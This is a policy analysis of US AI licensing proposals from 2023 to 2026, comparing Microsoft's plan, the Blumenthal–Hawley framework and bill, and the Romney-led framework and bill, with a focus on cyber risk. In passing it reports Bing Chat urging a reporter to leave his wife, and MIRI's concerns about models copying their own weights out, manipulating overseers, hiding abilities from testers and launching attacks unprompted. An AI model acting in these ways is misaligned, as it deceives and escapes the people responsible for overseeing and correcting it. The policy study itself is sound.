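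He mainly asked the senators to add more about the benefits of AI, especially how the government could use it to improve health care, education and public services. He also suggested that federal contractors should have to confirm that they followed standards based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from NIST. Congress could start with contractors whose AI systems affected people's rights or their access to essential services.

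In the May blueprint, Smith envisioned advance notice of large training runs and comprehensive risk assessments as conditions of a license, but in his testimony he wrote only that a licensing system "may require" them. He also went further than the blueprint, telling the senators that certain high-risk applications, as well as the most advanced models, should need a license. He called licensing "indispensable" in some high-risk cases but not enough on its own. For example, he said the FDA should still approve drugs that companies developed with AI.

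He also wanted countries to recognize each other's safety evaluations, as they do for aircraft, so that developers would not have to repeat the whole process in each market. Microsoft has supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for frontier models.

Hawley was more interested in Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, than in the details of licensing. Children could use it from the age of 13. He brought up a conversation from that February in which it had urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Smith replied that the reporter had spent two hours trying to break a system that only 20,000 people could use at the time. He said Microsoft had not foreseen the problem but had fixed it by the next day.

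The episode supports part of Smith's argument for licensing, that developers need to monitor models after release and be able to change them quickly. It also shows the limits of testing before release, because an agency would probably not have thought to test a two-hour conversation about a reporter's marriage either. Smith had acknowledged in the blueprint that Microsoft sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only when people started using it.

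Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft with their children. Smith said he wasn't asking for trust, and that this was why there should be a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed, and Smith did not agree to raise the minimum age.

By the following March, Microsoft was discussing licensing as one option for a narrower set of risks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, had asked for comments on open weights. In its response, Microsoft (2024) recommended voluntary frameworks for releasing them. It wrote that certain capabilities "could trigger" a duty to license the model or the environment running it. It gave the example of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and did not mention hacking there. The response was about open weights, so Microsoft may not have abandoned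 its broader plan.

### Microsoft's own interest

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and sold access to its models through Azure. Under the proposal, OpenAI would have needed licenses for its future models, and Microsoft would have needed them for its data centers. Any developer without its own licensed data center would have had to rent from a company that had one, and Microsoft was an obvious candidate.

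Smith replied that power companies and other infrastructure operators could get licenses for their own data centers, and that model developers could choose among several cloud providers or build their own facilities. He told Ossoff that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could manage it.

This answers the criticism that the plan would have reserved licenses for companies like Microsoft, but it doesn't address the cost of qualifying. GeekWire noted that Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on AI governance and that few competitors could match this. A small developer could have avoided the cost of securing a data center by renting a licensed one, but it would still have had to pay for its own risk assessments and testing.

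Having cloud providers help with enforcement would have created another conflict of interest. Microsoft might have had to report suspicious training runs by OpenAI, its partner, or by competitors that rented its computers. It would have had a financial reason to be lenient with OpenAI, and the reports on competitors could have revealed their plans. Smith did not propose a safeguard against either problem.

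However, self-interest alone doesn't explain Microsoft's support for licensing. Google also developed frontier models and ran a large cloud business, so it might have gained from the same rules. Yet Kahn reported that Google, in a policy paper published the week before Microsoft's plan, did not call for a new agency and instead asked existing regulators to update their rules.

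## What did Blumenthal and Hawley propose?

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley called for licenses for companies that develop advanced AI models. Two years later they introduced a bill that, instead of a license, would require developers to submit their most powerful systems for federal testing. Releasing such a system without taking part in the testing would be illegal, but the system wouldn't have to pass.

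The 2023 framework is a few hundred words long, with one paragraph on licensing. On September 12, Blumenthal told the subcommittee that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted comments, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year, Inside Privacy reported.

### The licensing paragraph

The framework text from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4, and companies that develop models "used in high-risk situations," such as facial recognition. This is broader than Altman's plan, which was for future models that might be much more capable than GPT-4. The framework also covers models that are not at the frontier, since a facial recognition program can be small and cheap to train, and the usual worry about it is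 its effect on civil rights.

The high-risk category also creates a problem for developers, because the customer decides how to use a model. If a police department bought a general image-recognition model and used it to identify protesters, the developer might need a license because of a use it had never planned.

To get a license, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain four programs:

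- risk management
- pre-deployment testing
- data governance, which usually means control over the data that goes into a model
- reporting of adverse incidents

The oversight body could audit companies that applied for a license. The senators did not mention audits of companies that already had one, though a later law could have added them.

The senators were more tentative about state enforcement, suggesting only "considering" whether state attorneys general should be able to enforce the same rules. Both had been state attorneys general, and Blumenthal told the hearing that they had a "deep and abiding affection" for the office's powers. State enforcement would have made the system less dependent on one federal agency, but companies might have faced different interpretations of the rules in different states.

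The oversight body would also report on new technology and on the economic effects of AI, including jobs. Its staff would follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, meant to keep companies from gaining control of the agency or hiring away its officials. Hawley had warned in May that companies usually capture the agencies that regulate them. The framework also includes a right to sue AI companies, which Hawley had preferred to an agency. They could not rely on Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

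### What the framework left open

At the hearing, Senator Ossoff said that any law would have to define "precisely what it is that we are regulating." The framework doesn't do this. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a "sophisticated" model but sets no threshold. If the license covered every model at least as capable as GPT-4, the number of covered models would grow each year as cheaper models caught up. If it covered only models as close to the frontier as GPT-4 was in 2023, the number would stay small.

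How registration relates to licensing is also unclear. The senators wrote that companies should have to "register" with the oversight body, and in the next sentence set out "licensing requirements." Registration might have been the first step of a license application, or a separate duty for companies that didn't need a license.

Blumenthal and Hawley also didn't specify what would require a license. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) took the framework to mean that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4. Smith preferred requiring a license to deploy models. Blumenthal described a licensing regime for "companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development," which sounds like a license for the company. That would be simpler to run than licensing each model, but a licensed company might then be able to release a much more dangerous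 model without a new review.

The framework's biggest gap concerns the standard for refusing a license. All four conditions concern a company's procedures. The oversight body could presumably refuse a license to a company with no testing program, but the framework doesn't specify what would happen if a company's excellent testing program showed that its model was dangerous.

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, thought the government would need to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could license AI companies. It offered its work on a database of past AI incidents as a starting point. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, published by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the plan but also called for a bill to contain specific criteria.

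The oversight body would almost certainly have been new. The framework's licensing paragraph refers only to "an independent oversight body," but its transparency paragraph refers to "the new oversight body." *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* (Kang, 2023), which drew on interviews with both senators, reported that they planned an independent federal office. Blumenthal was flexible about its name and mentioned Connecticut's Office of Artificial Intelligence. He expected the federal office to adapt rules from existing regulators, such as the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration, and to write new ones. The framework doesn't specify whether "independent" meant independent of the president, the industry, or both.

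### How the framework treated cyber risk

The framework doesn't mention cyberattacks, hacking or the protection of model weights. An agency could have included hacking skills in pre-deployment testing, or a developer's security in risk management, but the senators did not ask for either.

The paragraph on national security recommends export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, as well as from countries that commit gross human rights violations. These measures could stop an American company from selling a model to a hostile government, but they do little against model theft, because someone can steal the weights without going through legal export channels.

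The framework also calls for "safety brakes," such as requiring companies to tell people when AI is making decisions about them and giving people the right to have a human review those decisions. These differ from the emergency shutoffs that Microsoft had proposed. They would help someone whom an AI system had wrongly refused a loan, but they would not protect the bank from hackers.

Neither sponsor gave cyberattacks as a reason for licensing when they presented the plan. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023) refers to the "promise and peril" of AI and to protections for consumers and children. At the hearing, Blumenthal spoke about deepfakes, foreign interference in elections and lost jobs. Hawley was concerned about children, workers and Microsoft's business in China. Blumenthal came closest to cyber risk when he said he wanted to prevent American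 technology from "being stolen" in China, but he was discussing research centers there and did not propose security standards for AI developers.

One supporter, the Center for AI Policy, argued that advanced models were already making it easier to run large spear-phishing campaigns, in which attackers send convincing messages to chosen people to trick them into giving up passwords or other access. It also listed the danger that models could help people cause pandemics.

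### What Dally and Hartzog told the senators

Smith testified on September 12 with William Dally of Nvidia and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. None of them argued in the hearing room that models needed licenses because they could help people break into computers. Smith repeated his request for secure data centers. He also described Russian "cyber influence" operations that cost more than $1 billion a year, but these spread propaganda.

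Dally accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need "enhanced licensing and certification requirements." When Ossoff asked where to draw the line, Dally said it should depend on the application, because a model that chooses a medical procedure can kill a patient, while one that controls a building's temperature might only waste some power. He also wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models without huge barriers. His position is close to Montgomery's in May and has the same weakness.

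Dally dismissed the danger of AI escaping human control, saying that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction." He argued that a model takes an input and produces an output, so it can't do harm unless somebody connects that output to something harmful. He wanted a person between the output and its use in critical applications. Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true."

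Dally's argument works well for a model that only gives advice, but it is much weaker for AI agents. Developers deliberately connect agents to tools that let them run programs and use the internet without a person approving each step. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by September 2026, Blumenthal and Hawley were citing "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems."

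Dally also had doubts about the framework's export controls, which Blumenthal compared to the rules against spreading nuclear technology. Dally said that if foreign customers couldn't buy American chips, they would buy chips elsewhere, programmers would write software for those chips, and the US would lose its lead. Nvidia sells chips that the controls would cover, so it had an interest in this argument.

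Hartzog thought that licensing conditions like those in the framework could easily become too weak. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures," necessary but not sufficient, because companies could treat them as box-checking and keep the same harmful business models. He wanted Congress to regulate how companies design AI systems, impose duties of loyalty and care, and ban some practices outright.

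Hartzog and the sponsors differed most clearly on facial recognition. The sponsors would have licensed companies that developed it, whereas Hartzog wanted to prohibit it, or at least ban biometric surveillance in public places. His general rule was that if a company can't make a system safe, "it shouldn't exist." The framework had no equivalent ground for refusing a license. He still praised the senators for combining many different tools.

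Hartzog also saw limits to enforcement. Ossoff asked how anyone could know about a trained model running on an offline device. Hartzog agreed that the government could never track every copy, and worried that trying would require unprecedented surveillance.

Senator Kennedy said Congress was not close to writing a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose." He preferred to start with a simple requirement to label AI-generated content.

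### The 2025 bill

Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025, with Blumenthal as a cosponsor. The bill is much more specific than the earlier framework. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which would last seven years unless Congress renewed it.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
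| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of "sophisticated" general-purpose models, or of models used in high-risk situations | Developers of AI systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train |
| Main duty | Register, meet the conditions and get a license | Take part in the program and hand over what it requests |
| Oversight body | An independent body, apparently new | The Department of Energy |
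| Standard for refusal | Left open | None |
| Penalty | Enforcement by the oversight body and private lawsuits, with no amounts | At least $1 million a day |

The bill uses the same compute threshold as the Romney group's framework, but makes it hard to change. The Secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

A developer's duties would begin when it took steps to start a training run. They would also apply to a company that substantially modified someone else's system. On request, a developer would have to give the department the system's code, training data, weights, the software that runs it, and details of its training and design. Government testers would then try to defeat the system's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expected real attackers to use. The developer would get a formal report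 on the risks.

Nobody could release a covered system, even as open weights, without meeting these duties. The minimum fine would come to $365 million for a full year of violations, and the bill sets no maximum. The minimum alone would ruin most startups, but the largest AI companies could probably afford it.

The program would measure how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident." The definition covers all of the following, as well as attempts at them:

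- loss of control
- a risk that an adversary of the US government could turn the system into a weapon
- threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labor market
- scheming, in which a system deceives the people in charge of it

The bill covers cyber risk much better than the framework did, even though it doesn't mention hacking. Autonomous intrusion clearly counts as loss of control, which includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators." Cyber misuse counts if it involves an adversary of the government or threatens infrastructure such as the power grid. A model that helped ordinary criminals rob small businesses might not meet either test.

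The list omits model theft, which the bill could make somewhat more likely. If the department requested a developer's weights, there would be another copy to protect, and the bill contains no security rules for storing it.

In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley gave national security, civil liberties and labor protections as reasons for the bill. Blumenthal wanted a federal body to look for "threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties." A year later, in the letter that mentioned rogue agents, the two senators made the cyber argument much more directly, writing that these incidents had removed any doubt about what agents could do to the country's "cyber infrastructure."

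### Does mandatory evaluation amount to a license?

Hawley's office said the bill would require developers to submit information before they deployed a system. News reports described broader requirements that made the bill sound like a licensing law. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described fines for systems that operate without "government clearance," and Reason (2025) referred to "testing and approval" by the Energy Department.

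Hawley's office described the bill more accurately. Suppose the department finds that a new model can break into the control systems of power plants. The department has to describe the danger in its report and recommend ways to contain it, but the developer can still legally release the model the next day if it has taken part in the program and handed over everything the department requested. The bill is closer to a mandatory audit than to a licensing system, because whatever the department finds, it can't refuse permission to a developer that cooperates.

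However, the bill doesn't define "participate." The department could decide that a developer hasn't participated until the testing is finished, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing. Rather than risk a fine of $1 million a day, most companies would probably wait for the department to confirm that they could proceed. Developers would then need permission in practice, and the department could block a release by delaying its confirmation.

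The bill provides no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), and this would make delays more likely. The *Review* called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly lead to active regulation. That prediction is plausible, though Congress would have to pass another law to give the department a power of refusal. Blumenthal and Hawley postponed licensing rather than abandoning it, since the bill would require the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, including recommendations on licensing requirements and perhaps a new agency.

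Congress could remove the ambiguity with a sentence or two. To require only an evaluation, it could set a date after which the developer may release the system even if testing is incomplete. To create a license, it could add a passing standard and a power to refuse release.

### Does the bill open the way to nationalization?

The bill also requires the program to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures." This clause leaves the bill open to the criticism that it would let the government take over AI companies. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

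The charge is wrong as a claim about legal power. The department would write proposals but could not seize a company, a data center or a model. It could demand a copy of the weights, which is a considerable power, but the developer would keep its own copy and could continue selling access to the model.

The nationalization charge is more plausible as a claim about where the bill might lead. The bill would explicitly require a federal department to plan for nationalization as one possibility, and that department might already hold the code, data and weights needed for a takeover. The options are for a situation in which superintelligence "seems likely to arise," but the bill doesn't specify who would decide that or on what evidence, and the department could prepare its plans long before then. Someone who opposes nationalization under any circumstances therefore has a reason to object to this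 clause, but deleting it would not affect the testing or the ban on release.

### What happened to the bill

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action in mid-2026. In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, and Solender reported that the House was about to leave for a six-week recess without acting on AI. In early December Congress still had no clear consensus on any AI bill. If this one does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

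Two House proposals contain parts of the same idea. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft of nearly 270 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June 2026. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards. Large developers would have to report serious safety incidents. The Energy Department would help run a testbed where government and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together, a much smaller role than Hawley and Blumenthal gave the department.

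The ATOMIC Act, from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, is more like the Senate bill. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, it would also create a seven-year evaluation program at the Energy Department, require developers to provide access to their systems, and send Congress annual reports. It would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, which avoids relying on a compute threshold that goes out of date. But it covers only nuclear risks, such as a model's ability to produce sensitive nuclear information, and would leave most cyber misuse to other laws.

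## What did Romney, Reed, Moran and King propose?

Seven months after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their plan, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed a license with a much narrower purpose. They wanted to keep future AI models from helping anyone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They set out the idea in a letter and attached framework sent to the four leaders of the Senate's AI working group on April 16, 2024.

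In their letter, the senators also mentioned disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, but left those problems to other proposals (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). They hoped to "start a dialogue" and asked for comments by May 17 (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). In December the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, turned the framework into a bill. The bill would have let the Commerce Department block the release of a dangerous model, but it no longer required a license.

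### Which models the framework covered

A model would have needed a license only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and it was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for training operations.

A general chatbot trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would have met both conditions, and so would a model trained with as many operations but built only to find flaws in software. A weather model trained with that many operations would have been exempt, because it is not general-purpose and weather forecasting is not one of the four fields. A hacking model trained with 10^24 operations would also have been exempt, however good it was at breaking into computers.

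The plan treats cyberattacks as an extreme risk, so its exemption for small hacking models is a serious gap. The exemption exists because the senators chose to regulate "only the very largest and most advanced models," partly to avoid keeping new companies out of the market. Reed's office described the covered models as "still yet to be developed," so the sponsors apparently thought that no model on sale in April 2024 would need a license.

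### What companies would have had to do before release

The framework starts with companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI. They would have had to report large purchases and heavy use to the oversight body and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. As in Microsoft's plan, these duties could have exposed a training run that a developer had not disclosed, but the senators did not propose licensing data centers.

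The developer would have had to notify the oversight body before starting training, but would not have needed its permission. During development, the developer would have had to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to keep the model from leaking or being stolen. The senators wrote only that developers "could be required" to report on these measures.

Before release, the model would have gone through an evaluation and the developer would have needed a license. The evaluation would have covered only whether the safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks were sufficient. The oversight body could not have refused a license because a model was biased or threatened jobs.

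Unlike Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, this one therefore lets the oversight body refuse a license because of the model itself. However, the senators did not explain how good the safeguards had to be, who would run the tests, or how long the oversight body could take to decide. They also did not propose penalties.

Under the narrow evaluation, a developer could have been refused a license for weak safeguards against cyber misuse, but not for weak protection against model theft. A model that reliably refused to write malware could have qualified even if the developer kept its weights on a badly defended server. The oversight body would have needed another way to enforce the security standards, and the framework does not provide one.

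### How a tiered license would have worked

The license would also have determined how widely the developer could share the model. The framework mentions open-source deployment for low-risk models, and limited public use or deployment to vetted customers for higher-risk models.

A developer might apply for a license for a general-purpose model that is good at finding software flaws. If the evaluation shows that the model helps attackers no more than the tools they already have, the oversight body could allow open release, which would let anyone download the weights.

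If the model could find unknown flaws in common web servers and write code to exploit them, open release would be hard to justify because users could remove the safeguards. The oversight body might allow "limited public use", a term the framework doesn't define. This could mean an online service that helps people fix insecure code but blocks requests to attack a server.

Those restrictions would also hinder a hospital's security team testing its own servers. The oversight body could let the developer offer the model's full abilities to vetted customers like this team. The framework does not rule out releasing a restricted version to the public and a full version to defenders.

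Tiers suit cyber risk well because a yes-or-no license would force the oversight body either to keep such a tool from defenders or to let everyone have it.

The oversight body would still have to predict how people would use the model. It could later widen access to a model that turned out to be safer than expected, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. This is a good reason to start with a restrictive tier and loosen it later, but the framework does not mention moving a model between tiers or revoking a license.

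### Who would have granted the license

The senators offered four options for the oversight body:

- An interagency committee modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. It would bring together experts from different parts of the government.
- The Department of Commerce, using NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.
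- The Department of Energy, which has experience with powerful computers, classified information and national security, and oversees the national laboratories.
- A new agency, because frontier models pose risks that don't fit neatly into any existing agency's job.

Only one of the four options would have required a new agency. Under each option, the oversight body would have employed AI scientists and engineers alongside specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, some possibly on loan from other agencies.

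These loans would have been especially important for cyber risk. Some of the government's main experts on defending against cyberattacks work at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which the senators didn't suggest as a home for licensing. Either existing department on their list would therefore have had to borrow these experts to help prevent such attacks.

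### How strong was the evidence on cyberattacks?

The senators' framework was the only one of the four main licensing proposals to name cyber risk as a ground for refusing a license. King co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose recommendations led to the creation of a National Cyber Director, according to his office's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024).

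The letter's main passage on cyberattacks is only three sentences long. The senators wrote that AI models could help defenders but also help people create customized malware and automate attacks. They cited warnings from DHS and the FBI, along with four sources on ChatGPT and similar tools.

The senators took the DHS warning from the summary of the department's *Homeland Threat Assessment* (2023), which predicts that AI will probably strengthen adversaries' tactics and make cyberattacks larger, faster and harder to detect. They didn't quote a more alarming passage later in the assessment, where DHS reports that malicious actors "have begun testing" AI-developed malware against targets that include pipelines and railways. The passage doesn't identify an attacker or a victim, or describe any damage. It suggests that attackers were experimenting, but not that AI had made them more successful.

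The FBI warning came from a speech Director Christopher Wray gave in Atlanta in July 2023. He predicted that AI would enable attackers to develop more powerful and customizable capabilities, and said "it won't take them long to do it," according to CyberScoop's *Top FBI officials warn of ‘unparalleled’ threat from China and AI*. At a conference in Washington, he went further and said criminals and hostile governments were already exploiting AI, though VOA reported that he gave no specifics. The FBI may have had evidence it couldn't publish, but senators reading the letter had no way to judge it.

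The four other sources were a journal article, a Europol report, a security company's post about a tool called FraudGPT, and a demonstration by researchers at Check Point, another security company. Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen published the demonstration, *OpwnAI* (2022), within weeks of ChatGPT's release and warned that AI could help less skilled attackers by making it easier to write code. A demonstration like this can show that a model will help with an attack, but to show that it makes attacks more dangerous, researchers would also have to compare attackers who use it with attackers who rely on search engines and existing hacking tools.

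The demonstration also involved the original ChatGPT, while the senators' framework covered only future models, so the framework would have done nothing about ChatGPT even if it was already a serious danger. The demonstration is better evidence of a trend, since a model that could write simple malware in 2022 might have much more capable successors.

In April 2024, the public evidence was too weak to show that any existing model needed a license because of its hacking ability, and the senators did not claim that any did. They wrote that models "could one day" help terrorists or hostile governments cause widespread harm, and cited testimony by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. These warnings were a reasonable basis for preparing an oversight body, which could take years to set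 up, but they gave that body little help in deciding how much hacking ability was too much.

### MIRI's objection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, sent its comments to Romney's office on the last day of the comment period. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it covered only people's misuse of AI models. MIRI wanted evaluations for what it called model autonomy, in which a model causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended.

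MIRI gave the example of a model that launches a cyberattack on its own to get more resources or information. It also worried about models that copy their own weights out of the developer's systems or deliberately manipulate the people in charge.

MIRI acknowledged that testing for these dangers was much harder than testing for misuse and would probably require significant new research. In a misuse test, experts list the most dangerous things a person might do with the model, and testers see whether the model can help a non-expert do them. A test for autonomy has to find out what the model can do overall, including things nobody has asked it to do.

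MIRI wanted models tested throughout development because a model might attack other systems before its release. It also thought that cybersecurity standards should guard against a model escaping as well as being stolen. The special infrastructure for this could be expensive and slow to build, so MIRI wanted developers to start on it well before their models had dangerous abilities.

MIRI's criticism is mostly fair. In the letter, the senators consistently describe the danger as terrorists, hostile governments or other "bad actors" using a model. An oversight body might have stretched "cyber risks" to cover a model that broke into computers on its own, but would have had more trouble covering a model that deceived its developer. The framework also doesn't require any tests during training.

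The senators wrote in the letter that their framework would be "in addition to" proposals on other risks, and they did not argue against regulating loss of control. This partly answers MIRI. MIRI's own account of the difficulties also supports a narrower license, because an oversight body would struggle to justify refusing a license on the basis of a test that scientists didn't yet know how to run.

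### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

On December 19, 2024, Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). The sponsors had chosen the Department of Commerce from their four options, and the bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would have led the office. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would also put an under secretary of commerce in charge of AI security, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

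The sponsors also kept part of the committee idea. Eight agencies, including CISA and the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, which would have helped it compete for AI experts. The bill authorized $50 million for the office.

A release would have gone through these steps:

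1. The office designs an evaluation, which has to be ready within a year of the law's enactment.
2. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model and sends the results to the office with written notice that it wants to deploy the model.
3. The under secretary can begin a review and ask for more material. The review has to end within 90 days of the date the under secretary accepts the notice.
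4. The under secretary can prohibit deployment if the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer has to hear within five days of the end of the review and get an explanation.
5. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a 90-day deadline.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Other violations could have brought fines of up to $1 million a day. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill makes $1 million a day the minimum fine.

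The evaluation would have measured how much a model increased each risk above a baseline, meaning what a person could do with search engines, ordinary hacking tools and smaller AI models, but without any covered frontier model. As smaller models got better at hacking, the baseline would have risen, making it easier for a new frontier model with dangerous skills to pass. The test would therefore have become more lenient as the overall danger increased, although there is some logic to this, because blocking a model does little good if attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere.

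The bill differed from the framework in several other ways:

| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the threshold | Regular reevaluation | Commerce recommends any changes to Congress at least every two years |
| Computing capacity | Sellers and cloud companies report large purchases and heavy use, and check customers | Owners report large data centers; sellers and cloud companies check foreign customers |
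| Before training | The developer notifies the oversight body | No notice of individual training runs |
| Before release | The developer needs a license | The developer submits its test results, and the office can prohibit deployment |
| Possible decisions | A license for open release, limited public use or vetted customers | Prohibit deployment or allow it |

Under the bill, Congress would have had to pass another law to change the compute threshold, whereas MIRI wanted the oversight body to be able to update it itself. MIRI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, well below the threshold.

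The bill's definition of a covered model kept the framework's two conditions in slightly different words and added a third, that the model "is accessible to users in the United States." This condition would have covered foreign models that Americans could use. Read literally, however, it would have excluded every model still in training, including those the bill's safety and security standards were meant to protect. The sponsors can't have intended this, since the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who has only taken steps to start a training run, but a company could have used the wording to challenge the rules.

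### What replaced the license

*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, compares the reviews to those of CFIUS and describes a "presumption of approval." The phrase does not appear in the bill, but it fairly describes how the bill would have worked. A developer would not have needed a favorable decision. The under secretary would not have had to review every model, and could have blocked one only after finding that its risks were too high.

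The bill also didn't expressly require developers to wait for the review to finish before deploying a model. It banned only the deployment of a model that the under secretary had already prohibited. A developer could have published a model's weights the day after submitting its test results, and the weights could not have been recalled if the under secretary prohibited the model three months later.

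The Secretary of Commerce could have closed this gap with regulations, because the bill allowed the department to set timelines for these duties. A rule requiring developers to give notice 90 days before release would have given the office time to act. Without such a rule, oversight of open weights would have been weak, although the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* calls this the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight" of frontier AI.

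Dropping the tiers would have made it harder to deal with models with advanced hacking skills. The framework would have let the oversight body approve such a model for vetted defenders only, whereas the bill would have had the office judge whether the developer had done enough to keep the model from producing dangerous outputs. A developer that vetted every customer might still have failed that review, because the model would produce working attack code even if only for users such as a hospital's security team. The under secretary could have argued that vetting reduced the risk to national security enough to allow the release, but the bill did not expressly allow the office to approve a model on the condition that its users be vetted.

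The bill was stronger than the framework against model theft. CISA and other agencies would have developed or chosen cybersecurity standards to protect model weights. Developers who didn't follow them would have faced the daily fines, whereas the framework had no penalty. The office would also have checked compliance during its review, but it could have prohibited deployment only because of the five listed risks, so the usual penalty for leaving weights poorly protected would probably have been a fine.

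The sponsors did not take up MIRI's main recommendation. The bill barred the office from requiring evaluations for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It required standards for testing models during development, and its definition of that testing included a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" related to those five risks. This would probably have covered a model that attacked a company's servers without instructions, but might not have covered one that hid its abilities from testers, unless the developer could connect this to one of the five risks. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* describes the bill as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, but the bill's text supports only part of that claim.

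The bill also went against MIRI's advice on who should do the testing. MIRI had asked for external audits because AI companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework." Hassan's office called the bill's evaluation a "take-home test." The bill's proposed office would have designed the test and assessed the results, but the developer would have run it. A developer that failed, carelessly or deliberately, to bring out its model's hacking skills could have reported a low risk, and the proposed office would have had to spot the problem from the documents it received. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

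## How would the schemes have applied to the cyber-capable models of 2026?

In 2026, AI models broke into simulated company networks without human help, and a few broke into real ones during tests. Congress had enacted none of the four licensing proposals, so we can only infer how each would have applied to these models.

| Proposal | Covered models | Act that needs a license | What an applicant shows about cyber risk | Who decides |
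| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, May 2023 | Future models above a capability threshold | Release, and possibly training | Nothing on hacking as such, but a test of whether the model can copy itself out | A new agency, with outside auditors |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | "Highly capable" models, and the data centers that train and run them | Mostly release, plus running a data center | Tests for dangerous abilities (hacking not named) and a secure data center | A new agency |
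| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses | Unclear, probably developing such models at all | Nothing specific, only programs for testing and risk management | An independent oversight body |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King, April 2024 | Models above 10^26 training operations that are general-purpose or built for one of four sensitive fields | Release | That safeguards against cyber risks are sufficient | A committee, Commerce, Energy or a new agency |

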